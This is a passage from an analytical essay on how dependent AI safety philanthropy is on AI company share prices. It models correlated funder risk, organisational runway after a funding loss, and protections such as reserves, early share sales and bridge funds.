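Having many funders partly cancels out the ups and downs specific to each one (the first term), but not those they share (the second term).

With five funders and a correlation of 0.8, $V$ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. A group of $n$ independent funders would have a variance of $1/n$, so these five are about as safe as 1/0.84, or 1.2, independent ones. Adding more funders of the same kind would hardly help, because $V$ can never fall below $r$, and even a thousand of them would be no safer than 1.25 independent funders. But if one of the original five had wealth unconnected to AI, $V$ would fall to 0.58, equivalent to 1.7 independent funders.

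Real funders differ in size, so $n$ has to be replaced by the effective number of funders, which is between 1.7 and 2.7 for AI safety philanthropy in 2026. With a correlation of 0.8, both ends of that range are equivalent to about 1.1 independent funders. At 0.3, they are equivalent to 1.4 and 1.8. The OpenAI Foundation's rapid growth therefore makes the field less dependent on Coefficient's decisions, but perhaps no less dependent on the stock market.

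The 0.8 is an illustration, and recent share prices suggest it may be too high for ordinary weeks. On 4 December Nvidia fell 7.88 per cent and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 12.28 per cent, while Meta, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, fell 0.27 per cent (第一财经's *美股收跌* (2026)). Anthropic rose that day. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported that Bitcoin lost more than 13 per cent within 24 hours in the same week that Anthropic reached new highs.

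Daily price movements are a poor guide to a long slump. If customers lost interest in AI products, the fall would probably affect most AI companies, and investors who needed cash would sell other technology shares too. Something similar happened to technology shares and cryptocurrency in 2022.

The formula also covers only the risk that donors lose money. Five donors who own the same shares still protect a field against one of them losing interest. MacArthur left nuclear security while its endowment was growing, and Good Ventures stopped funding research on digital minds while it was very rich.

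### Ten months of runway

When donors lose wealth, their grants do not necessarily fall in proportion. After its losses in 2022, Open Philanthropy still paid what it had promised, but 30 to 60 per cent of its recent longtermist grants, by value, would not have met its new standard. It is therefore harsh, but not absurd, to test how a safety organisation would cope with losing 60 per cent of its income.

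Consider an organisation that spends $500,000 a month, receives the same amount in grants, and has $3 million in reserve. If it loses 60 per cent of its income, it still receives $200,000 a month. Its runway is

$$\frac{\text{reserves}}{\text{monthly spending} - \text{remaining monthly income}} = \frac{\$3{,}000{,}000}{\$300{,}000} = 10 \text{ months}$$

The table shows how much depends on what the organisation does before and after the loss.

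| Decision | Monthly deficit | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | $300,000 | 10 months |
| Cuts spending by 20% at once | $200,000 | 15 months |
| Cuts spending by 20% after six months | $300,000, then $200,000 | 12 months |
| Had already grown by half, keeps everyone | $450,000 | Under 7 months |

Before the fall, the organisation in the last row had expanded its income and spending to $750,000 a month but had not added to its reserves. Coefficient's advice to grow now is therefore good only if the new donors it expects do arrive. If they don't, the fastest-growing groups will run out of money first and have the most new staff to dismiss.

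The real runway would be shorter than these figures. An organisation that closes has to pay staff and rent through the notice period, and it can't use a grant restricted to one project to pay for another. Many young organisations also have less than six months' spending in reserve.

### How a fall would differ from FTX

If a fall in AI shares made a donor poorer, grantees would not normally have to return money they had already received unless the donor later went bankrupt. They could spend it without waiting two years to find out whether it was theirs, and they would probably suffer less stigma.

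The donors would also have a lot left. If Anthropic's shares fell 60 per cent below the offer price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $45 billion, enough to fund AI safety philanthropy for 25 years at the 2026 rate. FTX's bankruptcy, by contrast, ended the Future Fund. After a fall in AI shares, donors waiting for a recovery before selling would be a bigger problem for the field than a lack of wealth.

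Outsiders can see more warning signs at Anthropic than they could at FTX. Anyone can examine the company's finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from this filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic could be honest and still lose much of its value if its sales grew more slowly than it expects.

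A foundation with a diversified endowment would lose less from a fall in AI shares. If AI equity makes up 30 per cent of its assets and falls by 60 per cent, the foundation loses 18 per cent of its wealth, provided its other assets hold their value. The OpenAI Foundation, which has almost all its assets in one company, would lose nearly 60 per cent in the same fall.

A foundation can also spread the loss over time. Many American universities set their endowment spending according to the endowment's average value over about three years. Under this rule, a lasting 60 per cent fall would reduce spending by 20 per cent in the first year, 40 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third. Grantees would then have something like the three years of notice that MacArthur gave. But the foundation would have to spend a larger share of its remaining capital while prices were low, and would have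 less left if they never recovered.

### What protection costs

Reserves are the simplest protection, and the organisation controls them itself. In the example above, each extra month's spending in reserve, $500,000, would extend its runway after the loss by about seven weeks. But money held in reserve doesn't fund research in the meantime, a serious drawback for people who think AI may transform society within a few years. Some donors also see a large balance as a sign that a group doesn't need their help.

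Funders can protect grantees from a later fall in the donor's shares by paying multi-year grants in full at the start, provided the grantees keep the money in cash or short-term bonds. But the funder can then no longer stop a failing project, and it can start fewer new ones that year, as happened when the White House told the NIH to pay for more grants up front. If the donor turned out to be a fraud, the grantee would also have more unspent money that a bankruptcy trustee could demand.

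Donors can reduce their exposure to a fall in share prices by selling early. Shares in the chip company Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it went public, which hurt employees who had held on to them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, each sold more than $280 million of shares in the company's public offering. Any money from those sales that they set aside for charity no longer depends on the share price.

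Selling early can also be very costly. The FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of what they would be worth now. Anyone who sold at the low in late November 2026 missed a 64 per cent rise by 3 December. A donor who sells a fixed part of the holding every few months doesn't have to guess the best moment. This is probably worth some lost profit if the donor wants to fund research steadily, because later gains can't reopen a laboratory that has closed in a bad year.

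Employees who haven't yet decided where to give could put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. The fund can sell the shares straight away, but the donor doesn't have to recommend a grant soon, so the money can sit there for years.

A cap on any one donor's share of the budget protects a group if a donor changes their mind, but it protects much less against a fall in the stock market. A group with five donors who each give 20 per cent of its budget would meet almost any cap, but if all five own AI shares, it is hardly safer from a fall in those shares than a group with one such donor. A group that cares about this risk would have to ask donors how their wealth is invested, which few grantees are in a position to do.

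Public money depends less on AI share prices, so even a modest government programme could reduce the field's risk more than another rich technology investor could. But governments are slow, and the terminations of 2025 showed that they can stop paying for their own reasons. Britain's Alignment Project, which gets some of its money from Anthropic and Amazon, would have to grow enormously to replace even a tenth of Coefficient's giving.

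Funders could also agree in advance to provide bridge funding if one of them fails. Jewish foundations discussed this only after the Madoff fraud, when it was too late to agree. A fund to pay 1,000 junior researchers $10,000 a month for six months would need $60 million, about 3 per cent of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. It would have to hold cash or government bonds, because a promise from donors who own AI shares would be worth least when grantees needed it. Organisations might keep smaller reserves if they could rely on the fund. Funders could limit this by covering salaries only for people in training or recently hired.

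### Do non-profits with more kinds of income do better?

Researchers have tested the general advice to diversify many times and found a small benefit. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019) combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found that organisations with more varied income were in slightly better financial health on average. Another meta-analysis, *Does a More Diversified Revenue Structure Lead to Greater Financial Capacity and Less Vulnerability in Nonprofit Organizations?* (Lu, Lin and Wang, 2019), found that diversification slightly reduced financial vulnerability but brought no clear gain in financial capacity, meaning the resources an organisation has to work with.

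One reason for the weak result may be that stability and growth call for different strategies. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that American non-profits with more concentrated income grew faster. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) looked at 144 American non-profits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Most had grown that large by raising the bulk of their money from one type of source, such as government, and becoming very good at it. The study covered only organisations that succeeded, so it could not show how many others had tried the same strategy and closed.

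These findings apply only loosely to AI safety. Most studies measure diversification with the same sum of squared shares used to calculate the effective number of funders, but they apply it to types of income, such as donations, fees, government grants and investment returns. A safety group with grants from five foundations would therefore count as completely undiversified, and less diversified than a museum with one donor and a gift shop. The studies also compare organisations in mostly normal years, when a second source of income takes effort to maintain but there is usually no funding loss for it to offset. The late NIH grants that Tham and colleagues studied are a closer match, and there a second grant entirely prevented the loss of staff.

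### The case for one large funder

A group with one funder writes one application and one set of reports, but with ten funders it may need a full-time fundraiser, and its director will spend less time on research. If each of the nearly 500 applications to Carnegie's nuclear consortium took one person a week, applicants spent about ten person-years competing for $5.44 million.

A large funder can also hire more specialists than smaller funders could each justify, and it can commit a large sum quickly, as Coefficient did with Resolution. Five funders of equal size might each have waited for another to commit first. Only a rich funder could have taken on many of the grantees who lost FTX's support at once, as Open Philanthropy did.

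These are good reasons to concentrate expertise, but the money can still come from several fortunes and kinds of asset. Donors with different sources of wealth can share an application form, as Carnegie's partners do, and still decide separately what to fund. They can also hire the same advisers, which is cheaper but leaves the field exposed to those advisers' mistakes. The new donor who would best protect AI safety against a fall in AI shares might be someone whose fortune comes from a business unrelated to AI, such as supermarkets or farmland, and who is willing to pay for Coefficient's advice.
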